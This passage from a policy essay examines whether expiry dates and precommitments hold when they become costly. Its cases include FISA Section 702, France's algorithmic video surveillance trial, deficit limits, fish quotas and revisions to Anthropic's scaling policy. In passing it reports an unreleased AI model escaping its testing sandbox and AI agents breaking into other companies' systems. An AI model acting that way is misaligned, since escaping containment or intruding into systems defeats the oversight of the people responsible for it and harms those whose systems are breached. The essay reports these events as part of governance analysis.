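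Congress renewed the law in 2012, 2018 and 2024, and needed short extensions before the last two. According to FPRI (2018), Congress used a stopgap funding bill to move the deadline from December 31, 2017, to January 19, 2018, though it had known the date all year.

The renewals probably did some good. The FBI searched data collected under Section 702 for Americans' communications 119,383 times in 2022 and 7,413 times in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The 2024 renewal wrote the FBI's approval procedures for these searches into law, but the FBI already had those procedures, so the renewal can't explain the whole drop. The approaching deadline may also have given the FBI a reason to be careful.

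In April 2026 Congress extended the law by ten days, as Guariglia (2026) reported in *Keep Pushing*, and then by a few more weeks. The House voted 235–191 to renew it until 2029, but the Senate voted 52–47 against taking up the bill. A last short extension failed in the House on June 11, and the law expired the next day.

Very little happened when Section 702 lapsed. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that a transition clause keeps existing court orders in force until they expire, and a court had reportedly approved a year of collection in March. The agencies can therefore continue collecting until March 17, 2027. In November the director of national intelligence testified that the lapse had caused no substantial drop in collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* (2026). Late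 that month the senior Democrats on both intelligence committees wanted a renewal before the new Congress took office, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). Opponents wanted Congress to require warrants first.

It is sensible to allow time to wind down, as Texas also does. But once the orders run out, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target. It had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, and nobody could prepare that many applications. On June 6, six days before the law expired, two senior senators asked the administration to start identifying other ways to collect the intelligence.

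Congress also had less independent evidence to go on. President Trump had fired all three Democrats on the board that reviews such programs, and the FBI had closed an office that audited them for abuses, according to Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026). In September the administration missed a legal deadline to declassify a court opinion that could have informed the debate, according to Baratta's *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (2026).

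### Pesticide approvals

The European Union approves the active ingredient of a pesticide for up to 10 years at first, and usually for up to 15 on renewal. The manufacturer has to apply and supply the evidence. The EU's first review covered the roughly 1,000 substances that were on sale before 1993. By 2009 about 250 had passed and about 70 had failed. The other two thirds came off the market because manufacturers withdrew them or never submitted a complete file. Some were probably harmless products that sold too little to pay for the studies, so removal by default didn't necessarily pick out the dangerous substances.

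Later renewals have been less strict because, under the law, the European Commission extends an approval if the decision on renewing it is late for reasons beyond the manufacturer's control. Approval of the weedkiller glyphosate was due to expire at the end of 2015. The Commission extended it twice, renewed it for five years in 2017, extended it for another year in 2022 and then renewed it until 2033. In February 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that such extensions must be exceptional and that the Commission can't grant them automatically.

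In December 2025 the Commission proposed to end fixed terms for most substances and instead select particular ones for a new review. It argued that routine renewals take up reviewers who could be assessing newer and safer products. That may be a good trade-off for chemicals that scientists keep studying anyway, but it would work badly for slow harm from AI. Someone would need a reason to select a system for review, and in the case of the benefits office nobody had one for ten years.

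Under US pesticide law, the Environmental Protection Agency must review each registration every 15 years, but a registration doesn't expire if its review is late. The first round covered 726 groups of products and was due by October 2022. The agency didn't finish, and Congress moved the deadline to October 2026. Manufacturers could keep selling the products in the meantime.

### France's video surveillance trial

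The closest case for AI is a French law of May 19, 2023, passed for the Paris Olympics. It let police and transport operators run AI software on live camera footage at large sporting, recreational and cultural events until March 31, 2025. The software flagged eight kinds of incident, such as intrusions, abandoned objects and crowd surges, to an operator, who decided what to do. It could not use facial recognition or match people automatically against police files. There was a real need for it, since the national rail company had about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen people to watch them.

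Parliament also required an independent evaluation, which appeared in January 2025. Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images* (2025) found the software broadly satisfactory at detecting intrusions, irregular traffic and crowd density. It was uneven at spotting guns and abandoned objects, and very poor at spotting fires and people who had fallen. Its alerts led to few interventions, and it added little where many police were already present, as they were at the Olympics. The committee had trouble counting what the software missed. It found that the trial, as it stood, did not violate civil liberties, and left politicians to decide whether to end it, extend it or make it permanent.

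Parliament first tried to extend the trial through a bill on transport safety. The Constitutional Council struck out the extension on April 24, 2025, because it had nothing to do with the original bill, as the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) noted in a legal submission. The trial had expired by then, and for more than half a year police had no legal basis for using the software. The government then included an extension to the end of 2027 in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics, and that extension became law.

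Long before that date, a law of August 18, 2026, known as RIPOST, extended the trial to the end of 2030, so a trial meant to last 22 months will now run, with a gap, for more than seven and a half years. The law also allowed the software around buildings and public places that are especially exposed to terrorism or serious violence. The Constitutional Council limited each authorization for a permanently threatened site to three months, renewable, according to Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale… comment la police surveille vraiment les manifestations* (2026). In early October, lawyers were still waiting for the interior ministry to publish the list of sites.

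The Sénat, the upper house, judged the results too limited and patchy to justify either making the trial permanent or abandoning it, and favored an extension. Deputies in the Assemblée nationale also said it was too early to judge, and that this justified continuing. Weak evidence thus helped those who wanted to continue the trial, although under a sunset clause it is supposed to count against them.

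The extension has some justification. Police first used the software in April 2024, when half of the trial was over, and a member of the Assembly's law committee said that lack of time had affected the choice of software and its settings. A second trial designed to answer the open questions would have been reasonable. But the RIPOST law made the trial wider and longer, and La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) asked whether the evaluation committee would be reappointed. The group opposes the technology altogether and sees the extension as part of a strategy of small steps. Its *Loi RIPOST, quand Nuñez attaque* (2026) cites a precedent from 2007, when French police began a two-year trial of number-plate readers that a ministerial order made permanent in 2009.

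The expiry date still achieved more than an open-ended permission would have. It led to a public account of what the software couldn't do and stopped its use for a time. Parliament also doesn't approve every proposal. A proposal to allow similar software in shops left committee with an end date of 2031, and the full Assembly cut that to 2027. An attempt to include the proposal in the RIPOST law failed.

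### Reviews that can end in refusal

The French expiry date had force because using the software without permission was illegal. In January 2026 France's highest administrative court ruled that no law allowed the city of Nice to use algorithms to analyze all its footage. Under US administrative law, by contrast, a federal license for a continuing activity generally doesn't expire while the agency considers a timely application to renew it. If that rule covered AI permissions, a system whose operator applied on time could keep running for as long as the regulator took to decide.

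Rules for governments' own use of AI mostly require review but don't make permission expire. Canada's federal departments must assess the impact of an automated decision system before using it, and update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions change. The rules set no date on which an unreviewed system has to stop. The Netherlands adopted a provisional framework for police facial recognition in 2023 and planned to evaluate it within three years, but that evaluation applies to the framework rather than to each use of the technology.

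The EU's AI Act comes closer, because certificates from outside assessors expire unless a new assessment extends them. They last at most four years for AI in listed high-risk uses and five for AI in regulated products. But developers assess most listed systems themselves, including those that decide who gets benefits, so these systems have no certificate to expire.

A regulator writing an expiry rule for the benefits office could combine the independent report used in Texas with the hard stop used in France. The office would supply its records, but outside reviewers would choose which claims to test and publish the results before anyone decided whether to renew. In France, the users unanimously praised the software, and the Senate gave this as a reason to extend the trial. Users know things that reviewers don't, but they also have a stake in renewal because they would lose the system if it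 expired.

Staggered expiry dates also help. If permissions for all of a ministry's offices ended on the same day, refusing to renew them would stop benefits across the country, so nobody would refuse. If the offices came up for renewal one at a time, the others could lend staff to an office whose permission wasn't renewed.

### When nobody can do without the system

According to Michigan Public (2026), the government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. A legislator who believes that will be very reluctant to let collection stop, whatever a review finds about abuses. By the benefits office's tenth year, the ministry is in the same position on a smaller scale.

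A planned expiry is easier to survive than an outage, though, because the office knows the date and can retrain people while the system is still running. Refusal is a realistic option as long as:

*time to restore human operation ≤ wind-down period + time claimants can wait*

With a year to wind down and claimants able to wait six weeks, the office has 58 weeks. If the time it needs grows at a steady rate from two weeks in the second year to 78 in the tenth, the position is as follows:

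| Year | Weeks needed to restore manual work | Survives a sudden outage (6 weeks) | Survives a planned expiry (58 weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 12 | No | Yes |
| 8 | 31 | No | Yes |
| 10 | 78 | No | No |

So a generous wind-down keeps the threat of refusal credible for about five more years. But the office has to start retraining staff as soon as the wind-down begins, and it will do that only if it believes the permission will end. An office that expects a last-minute extension won't retrain anyone, so it can't stop when the date arrives, and it gets the extension.

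The ministry could break this circle by letting an office apply to keep the system only if it had recently returned to manual work successfully. An office that could not manage manually would get one short extension, with no new automation, to rebuild its staff.

France could let its trial lapse partly because people still watched the screens. In Aulnay-sous-Bois, near Paris, 23 staff take turns monitoring 550 cameras. The town had to stop using its own AI software in 2023 when it wasn't chosen for the national trial, and went back to ordinary monitoring. Its police chief told AFP that in ten years there may no longer be humans behind the cameras, according to Boursorama's *Vidéosurveillance et IA, sujet de discorde politique à Aulnay-Sous-Bois*. If that happens, ending permission for the AI would leave nobody watching the cameras, and a council would find that very hard to vote for.

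### What renewals cost

People who use a system want to know that they can keep it. Congress favored this kind of security in early December 2026, when it sent the president an energy permitting bill that would lengthen certain water-discharge permits from five to ten years, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). The bill would also limit the government's power to revoke permits that earlier administrations granted, as Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026) explains.

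That makes sense for a power plant, which takes decades to pay for itself. A benefits office that subscribes to an AI service has far less money at stake, though a supplier that builds a custom system for the office has more. Some uncertainty about renewal is useful here because it gives the office a reason to keep its caseworkers. But the office then pays for both the system and the staff, and it may put off improvements that would help claimants.

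Every renewal also gives somebody a chance to bargain. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains that special interests use sunset bills to make government bigger because the legislature has to pass them. In 2017 the state's lieutenant governor held back a bill that would have kept the medical board from expiring, to force a special session on property taxes and restroom use by transgender people. In June 2026 Trump refused to approve a renewal of Section 702 without an unrelated election law, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone* (2026). The House's version of the renewal also banned a central bank digital currency.

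The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law has published an argument for ending this cycle by making Section 702 permanent and letting Congress amend it as needed. But Congress could have amended the law at any time since 2008, and it has mostly done so when a deadline forced it to. Keeping renewals separate from other business would be a better remedy. France's rule against unrelated amendments did this in 2025, forcing the government to find a relevant bill for the extension. Giving the decision to a regulator would also reduce the bargaining, although suppliers would then lobby the regulator.

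Overloaded reviewers are the most serious problem, because they can make a strict rule lax in practice without anyone changing it. Suppose a ministry has issued 200 AI permissions and has staff for 40 full reviews a year, so it can review each permission every five years. If the law sets a two-year term, 100 permissions come due every year, and the ministry has to extend 60 of them without review or shut down systems that may be working well. If it extends them automatically, the average gap between reviews is still five years, despite the two-year term. Texas avoids this by matching the term to the workload. It spreads its reviews of 134 bodies over 12 years, or about 11 a year.

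### How long a term should be

AI developers replace their models every few months, so a permission granted in January may cover quite a different system by summer. This seems to favor very short terms, although the French trial shows that a term can be too short for anyone to learn much. A regulator who wants evidence should at least count the term from the first day of use, not from the day the law passes.

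Separate deadlines for the system and the institution make more sense. A new model needs a new check before it decides any claims, which the office can do in weeks by running the model on old claims. The AI Act similarly requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. The effect on caseworkers takes years to measure and depends much more on how much work they have handed over than on which model does it. Reviews of that effect can be less frequent, with a skills test and a drill every year in between.

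Section 702 had two deadlines of this sort. A court reviewed the program's procedures every year, and Congress reconsidered the whole power every few years. France now has two as well, but the shorter one, a three-month limit on each authorization, can be renewed for as long as the threat to a site persists. A site could therefore get about 17 authorizations in a row before the end of 2030 without anyone checking whether the software had ever helped.

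The table sets an upper limit on the long deadline for the benefits office. Between the fourth and fifth years, the time the office needs to restore manual work passes six weeks, and after that it could no longer cope with a sudden failure. If a thorough review takes a year, it should start about three years into the first permission, so that the ministry decides in the fourth year, while it can still choose freely. Later terms could be longer if drills show that the office isn't getting slower.

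The ministry with 200 permissions can do 40 reviews a year, so it could cover only 120 systems in a three-year cycle. To keep to that cycle, it would have to hire more reviewers or save full reviews for systems whose loss would hurt people, such as the one that decides disability claims.

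## Whether commitments hold when they become costly

Even with enough reviewers, the ministry has to act on what they find. In the first year it may fully intend to switch off any system that fails its review, but by the tenth year it may prefer almost any alternative to doing so.

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained how this happens to sensible people in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They called a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best plan when people make it but not when they have to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened and their goals haven't changed. In one of their examples, a government wants to keep houses off a flood plain, so it announces that it won't build dams there. Builders know that once people live on the plain, the government will prefer building dams to letting the houses flood, so they build houses anyway.

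Suppose the ministry tells the benefits office to keep enough practiced caseworkers, and threatens to switch off the AI system if the office lets them go. The payoffs here are invented:

| What the office does | What the ministry does | Ministry's payoff | Office's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its caseworkers | Nothing | 10 | 6 |
| Lets them go | Switches the system off | −20 | −10 |
| Lets them go | Waives the rule | 4 | 9 |

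Once the caseworkers have gone, switching off the system leaves claimants unpaid. The ministry's payoff would be −20 if it enforced the rule and 4 if it waived it, so it waives the rule. The office's managers expect this, so they let the caseworkers go, for a payoff of 9 instead of the 6 they would get by keeping them. The ministry ends up with 4, when it could have had 10 if the caseworkers had stayed.

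The managers don't need to be certain that the ministry will act. If they put the chance at p, letting the caseworkers go is worth 9 − 19p to them, which is less than the 6 they get for keeping the rule once p exceeds about 16%. A smaller threat would be more believable. If the ministry took 4 from the office's budget and left the system running, it would lose nothing by carrying out the threat, and the office would get only 5 for breaking the rule.

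Kydland and Prescott's officials want the same things throughout, but real officials also tend to give extra weight to whatever is immediate. Suppose waiving the rule for a year saves 2 at once and adds 3 to the harm a decade later, and an official counts anything in the future at half its value. Years ahead, both amounts are halved, so the official weighs a saving of 1 against a harm of 1.5 and promises to enforce the rule. When the year arrives, the saving counts in full but the harm is still halved, so the official weighs 2 against 1.5 and waives the rule.

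The philosopher Jon Elster examined the remedy, self-binding, in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). He defined it as deciding something now that makes a later decision more likely, by setting up some process in the outside world, so a firm resolution alone doesn't count. Ulysses had his crew plug their ears with wax against the Sirens' song, tie him to the mast, and bind him tighter if he begged to be let go. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster was more doubtful about applying this idea to politics, because a parliament can usually untie itself and many supposed cases of self-binding are really one group binding another.

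### When nothing looks wrong

Ulysses had heard about the bones on the Sirens' beach, but the benefits office has no such warning. When its tripwire fires, at 30 posts of delegated work against a cap of 27, the backlog is gone and claimants are getting their money on time. If a claim that takes an hour by hand takes 20 minutes with AI, taking back three posts of work would require about two more people. The office would have to pay their salaries from this year's budget in return for a lower chance of trouble some years from now.

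An official who enforces the rule will probably be blamed for the expense, and if the harm never comes, the rule will look unnecessary. An official who waives it may have changed jobs before anything goes wrong, and by then nobody will be able to tell which of many causes was responsible. Each waiver is also small. Exceeding the cap by three posts one year is not an emergency, and neither is exceeding it by four the next.

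Bank supervisors put off acting even when they had a list of the banks in trouble. A ministry facing a slow harm has less warning than that to prompt it to keep its commitment.

### Deficit limits

Government borrowing is a fair comparison because limiting it also has immediate drawbacks and delayed benefits. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 set falling ceilings for the US federal deficit. If the deficit was forecast to exceed the coming year's ceiling, the law required automatic cuts to many programs. Congress raised the ceilings in 1987 and abandoned them in 1990.

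| Fiscal year | Ceiling set in 1985 ($ billion) | Ceiling set in 1987 ($ billion) | Actual deficit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |

Every year, the deficit exceeded the ceiling then in force. Because the cuts depended on the forecast deficit instead of the actual one, optimistic assumptions about the economy could prevent them. Congress could also lower the forecast by moving a military payday from one budget year into another. By the autumn of 1990 the economy was weakening and the law required cuts of more than $80 billion, which neither party was willing to make.

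The replacement worked better. It capped the spending that Congress approves each year and required Congress to offset the cost of new tax cuts and benefits. Congress controls those decisions, whereas the deficit also depends on the economy. The caps held fairly well through years of deficits. Once the budget went into surplus in 1998 and nothing seemed to be wrong, Congress began getting around them by labeling ordinary spending as an emergency. It did this even for the 2000 census, although the Constitution has required a census every ten years since 1790.

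The European Union limits its members' deficits to 3% of GDP. Germany had pushed for penalties in the 1990s, but by 2003 both Germany and France were over the limit, and the finance ministers suspended the procedure against them. The EU's Court of Justice annulled that decision in 2004, and the governments loosened the rules the following year. After the debt crisis, they made fines almost automatic. Since 2011, a fine the European Commission recommends has taken effect unless a large majority of ministers votes against it. In the first real test, in 2016, the Commission recommended a fine of zero for Spain and Portugal.

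The EU has never fined a country for its deficit, but in 2015 it fined Spain about €19 million because the region of Valencia had misreported its figures. A fine for misreporting is easy to impose because it is small and the offense is hard to defend, whereas a large fine for borrowing too much adds to the borrowing.

The limit did have an effect. In *Bunching at 3 Percent* (2018), Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender estimated what deficits would have looked like without it. They found that the rule had reduced the number of large deficits, but also the number of surpluses, because deficits clustered around 3%. An office with a cap of 27 posts may likewise stay near 27 for years, including some when it would otherwise have delegated less.

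### Fish quotas

EU fisheries ministers meet every December to set the following year's catch limits, after receiving scientific advice. In *Landing the blame* (2016), Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues found that between 2001 and 2015 ministers set about seven in ten limits above the advice, by 20% on average. By 2020 the share had fallen to roughly four in ten, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts. Fleets would eventually catch more if lower limits allowed stocks to recover, but ministers who accept cuts have to explain them at home the following month.

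The EU's plan for the Baltic Sea required ministers to set catches so that a stock had less than a 5% chance of falling below its limit. In 2023, forecasts for herring in the central Baltic put the chance above 5% even with no fishing, so the Commission proposed closing the directed fishery. The ministers cut the quota by 43% but kept the fishery open. About a month later, the Commission proposed deleting the 5% rule, partly because of how closures would affect fishing communities.

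The following year scientists more than doubled their recommended catch for that stock, so the ministers may have been right about the herring. But they couldn't have known that when they decided, and a rule that lapses whenever it requires a closure won't protect the next stock that needs one.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-known precommitment in AI was Anthropic's promise, in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, to pause training or deployment if its models became too capable for its safeguards. Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company kept its existing protections but turned some future ones, such as security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry. The company also added regular risk reports and a public list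 of safety goals that it said were not hard commitments.

Anthropic (2026) blamed ambiguous thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that no company could put in place alone. In biology, for example, the threshold was ambiguous because Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests. Anthropic could therefore no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

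Williams and Freund report another reason, which is that time inconsistency affects the measurement itself. If crossing a threshold triggers very expensive safeguards or a pause, the company has an incentive not to declare that it has crossed it.

The promise always had an exception, which in 2023 covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a catastrophe. The policy's second version, in October 2024, extended it to any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who had sketched tripwires for AI in 2024, led the work on version 3.0. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but concedes that people could easily get the impression it was binding itself to the mast. By Elster's definition it never was, because the people who wanted release from the commitment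 could change the policy themselves.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises that others had relied on. In an earlier exchange, a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, and a senior employee replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. Oliver Habryka, another critic, recalls employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Even so, thezvi would rather Anthropic retreat from its commitments openly than silently.

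Williams and Freund first reacted negatively but later reached a similar view. They had never thought a pause likely, and they consider honesty about constraints better than a commitment nobody will follow. But they worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding the same transparency. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by then. OpenAI's 2025 framework already allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

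Both companies later paused some of their work anyway. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on August 18 that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, refers to a training pause in September that caused a real competitive setback, and proposes shared safety thresholds for companies. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic has stopped the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next one from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models.

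So a company can pause without having promised to. In April, thezvi had promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever made a long and costly pause, though it is debatable whether six weeks counts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

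These pauses are weak evidence about whether commitments would hold against slow harm. They came in a year when AI agents had broken into other companies' systems and the whole industry was alarmed. None happened because a measure had crossed a threshold while business was going well.

The promises that replaced the old one are also softer. In September, the leaders of six companies signed an accord at the White House that Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by board members. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that it isn't legally enforceable, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic and OpenAI had also promised outside evaluators the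 same kind of access employees have. By December, thezvi complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators weren't getting full access, because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

### The AI Act's new dates

The EU passed a law to delay its AI Act's duties on high-risk AI, even though a law with a fixed start date should be harder to drop because stopping it takes another law. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, less than nine months before the duties were due to begin. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply, and some countries had not named their regulators. The duties for listed uses, including decisions about public benefits, moved by 16 months to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year to August 2028.

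The missing standards were a real problem, because companies would have had to guess what the law required. But the delay permanently increases the number of exempt systems, since the Act largely exempts those already on the market when the duties begin, unless their developers significantly change the design. Existing systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, so a benefits office could depend on one for years before the duties applied.

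### The incentive to evade

Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value is lost by limiting AI, the stronger the incentive to evade the limit, and that such limits may therefore be only stopgaps. At the benefits office, the ministry would have to give up far more to keep the same rule as AI improved. Deciding a fifth of claims by hand takes 40% more staff time than using AI for everything if AI makes a caseworker three times as fast, and 180% more if it makes the caseworker ten times as fast.

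Competition adds to this, because firms that keep people in charge may lose business to firms that don't. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* made much the same argument about the AI industry. It argued that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI development, and that Anthropic would expect to take part if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Several well-resourced labs in different countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who judges. One lab could pause immediately, but that would mostly change which lab leads.

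Inspection would be enough if every lab wanted to pause as long as the others did, because each would stop once it could see that the others had. But Anthropic writes that the incentive to cheat is enormous, since a lab that continued in secret could take the lead, and that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. If so, a pause would need penalties for cheating as well as inspection.

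The countries that fish mackerel in the northeast Atlantic have often accepted the total catch that scientists advised but not agreed on how to share it. Each then set its own quota, and from 2010 on the quotas together exceeded the advice by an average of 39%. For 2026, scientists advised a cut of 70%, to about 174,000 tonnes, but Norway, Britain, the Faroe Islands and Iceland agreed on about 299,000.

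The argument from competition is much weaker for the benefits office. Claimants can't take their claims to a faster office in another country, and one ministry can impose the same cap on all its offices. The pressure there comes from the budget, and a government can decide to bear the extra expense. Private insurers that decide disability claims do compete, so a cap on them would need to cover the whole market.

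### What makes a commitment last

| Commitment | Force of law | Response | Who could waive it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US deficit ceilings | Yes | Automatic cuts | Congress | Raised after two years, gone after five |
| EU deficit limit | Yes | Fines, almost automatic since 2011 | Finance ministers; in practice the Commission too | No fine for a deficit |
| EU catch limits | Yes, though the scientific advice isn't binding | A yearly decision | Fisheries ministers | Often above the advice |
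| Anthropic's pause | No | Promised by the company | Anthropic's board | Dropped after 29 months |
| AI Act duties on high-risk AI | Yes | Start on a set date | EU legislators | Postponed before they began |

Legal force and automatic action both help a commitment hold, but neither was enough in these cases. They force anyone who wants to break the commitment to do so publicly and gather the votes, which takes time and attracts critics. In most of the cases, the people who could release themselves from the commitment also bore the burden of complying with it, or answered to those who did. That is probably the main weakness, although five cases chosen partly because they are well known can't prove it.

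The best evidence for putting someone else in charge comes from monetary policy. Governments are tempted to allow a little inflation to boost growth before an election, which was Kydland and Prescott's main concern. Many countries have since given independent central banks control of interest rates. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared rich countries in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993) and found lower inflation where the bank was more independent, with no sign of worse growth. Countries whose voters hate inflation may also be the ones that choose independent banks, so the lower inflation can't all be attributed to independence. For the benefits office, the equivalent would be an auditor whose budget doesn't shrink when caseworkers' salaries rise, and who alone could suspend the cap.

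Penalties work best when they are small enough to impose, as the fine for Valencia's figures was. A body whose only penalty is catastrophic tends to find reasons not to impose it.

Public reporting takes little effort and can keep people working toward a goal. Anthropic gave itself until January 1, 2027, to find weaknesses in its safeguards at least as well as outside bounty hunters do, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met this goal on October 6. But the company chose the goal and judged whether it had met it. Reporting also can't create a penalty for missing a target that the public doesn't care about, and few people would read that a benefits office is three posts over its cap.

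A commitment that depends on rivals has a different weakness, because its conditions may not be met. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to delay development if it has built, or will soon build, a model that can largely replace top research teams and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The policy also commits Anthropic to match competitors' safety measures if all competitors near that level have strong ones. Neither commitment covers a close race in which one rival lacks strong safety measures, a situation Anthropic considers likely enough to prepare for.

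### When breaking the rule is right

The people who write a rule know less than the people who later apply it. The benefits office's cap of 27 posts used an untested safety factor of 0.5. If simulations later showed that 0.7 was safe, the cap would be 54 × 1 × 0.7, or about 38 posts. An office with 30 posts would have been within that limit all along, and enforcing the old cap would have meant paying two people unnecessarily.

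Anthropic has changed some of its commitments in ways that look like learning. Its 2023 policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a reason for stricter safeguards. A year later, the company decided that this ability, at the level it had specified, justified more testing but not stricter safeguards. It also stopped requiring a full assessment every three months, because frequent tests were taking time from better ones. Both changes made the policy easier for Anthropic to follow, but that doesn't make them wrong.

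Four questions help to tell a revision from a retreat:

- Did the change come well before the threshold was close, or when it was about to bind?
- Does the stated reason concern the harm, or only the cost of preventing it?
- Would anything still force a stop under the new rule?
- Did somebody who gains nothing from a looser rule approve it?

The evidence is often mixed. Congress replaced its deficit ceilings just as they were about to require enormous cuts, but the new limits restrained it more than the old ones had. The EU delayed the AI Act at the last moment for a reason anyone could check and set a new fixed date, though a second delay would be much harder to justify.

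In May 2025, the same month it activated stricter security for some models, Anthropic narrowed that security standard so it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The timing was bad, but the reason was about the risk itself, since the main worry was that many users would get around the safeguards, and few employees were in a position to steal a model.

The commitment on automated AI research has held up less well. In 2025 Anthropic promised that once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the company would make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 replaced this threshold with a much higher one, based on a doubling in the pace of AI progress. In July 2026 the company added that steady progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The change makes sense for catching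 the start of runaway self-improvement, which is the company's aim, but it came while the share of research that AI led at Anthropic was rising from 1% to 26%. A threshold defined by acceleration also won't be triggered by a steady handover of work from people to machines, however far it goes.

A ministry could settle part of this in advance by letting stricter rules take effect at once and looser ones only after a delay. The US Constitution similarly delays changes to congressional pay until after the next House election. If the ministry raised the benefits office's cap from 27 posts to 38, the new cap would apply from the following year, and the office would still have to start taking back the three posts that put it over the current cap.

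## Comparison with precaution in environmental and financial regulation

A ministry that restricts the benefits office's AI system before anyone has shown that it does harm is acting on suspicion. Environmental regulators have done the same for decades, and have argued for nearly as long about when they should. They disagree about the precautionary principle, which has several versions and holds that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against serious harm.

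### Weak and strong versions

Governments adopted the best-known version of the precautionary principle in 1992, as Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", they may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. A government can still decline to act because the threat is minor or the measure is too expensive.

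The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explains how the EU applies the principle to the environment and to the health of people, animals and plants. It applies when scientists have identified a potentially dangerous effect but cannot determine the risk. Whether to act is then a political decision, and the action can be as mild as funding research. Measures must be proportionate and not aim for zero risk, which rarely exists. Officials must also compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting.

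The European Commission treats precautionary measures as provisional, but it ties their review to scientific progress rather than to a date, so a restriction stays until the evidence improves. This suits slow harm, because a restriction with a fixed end date could lapse just before the evidence arrived. The Commission also notes that when an effect appears 10 or 20 years after exposure, people can reduce it only at the time of exposure, when the causal link is hardest to prove.

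Strong versions of the precautionary principle go further. Under the UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature, activities should not proceed when people don't fully understand their potential adverse effects. In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, and agreed that whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof. European law already applies this rule to medicines, pesticides and food additives. For most other products, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, consumers must show a danger, though regulators can reverse the burden case by case.

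A strong version of the precautionary principle, which requires proof of safety before use, would be nearly impossible to satisfy for slow harm from delegation. Suppose a supplier had to prove that its system would not make caseworkers' skill fall by 2% a year. Gerrodette's formula gives 13 annual tests over 12 years, assuming 10% noise in the tests, a 5% chance of clearing a system that causes such a decline and an 80% chance of clearing a harmless one. The caseworkers would have to use the system throughout those years, but the rule forbids its use until the proof is complete. It makes more sense to require proof of the system's accuracy before the first sale and assess its effect on staff at the renewal review.

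### Risks on every side

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is the best-known critic of strong precaution. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle as sensible but objects that strong ones forbid every course of action, including inaction, because each carries some risk. Long testing of new drugs protects people from bad medicines but makes others wait for good ones. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal.

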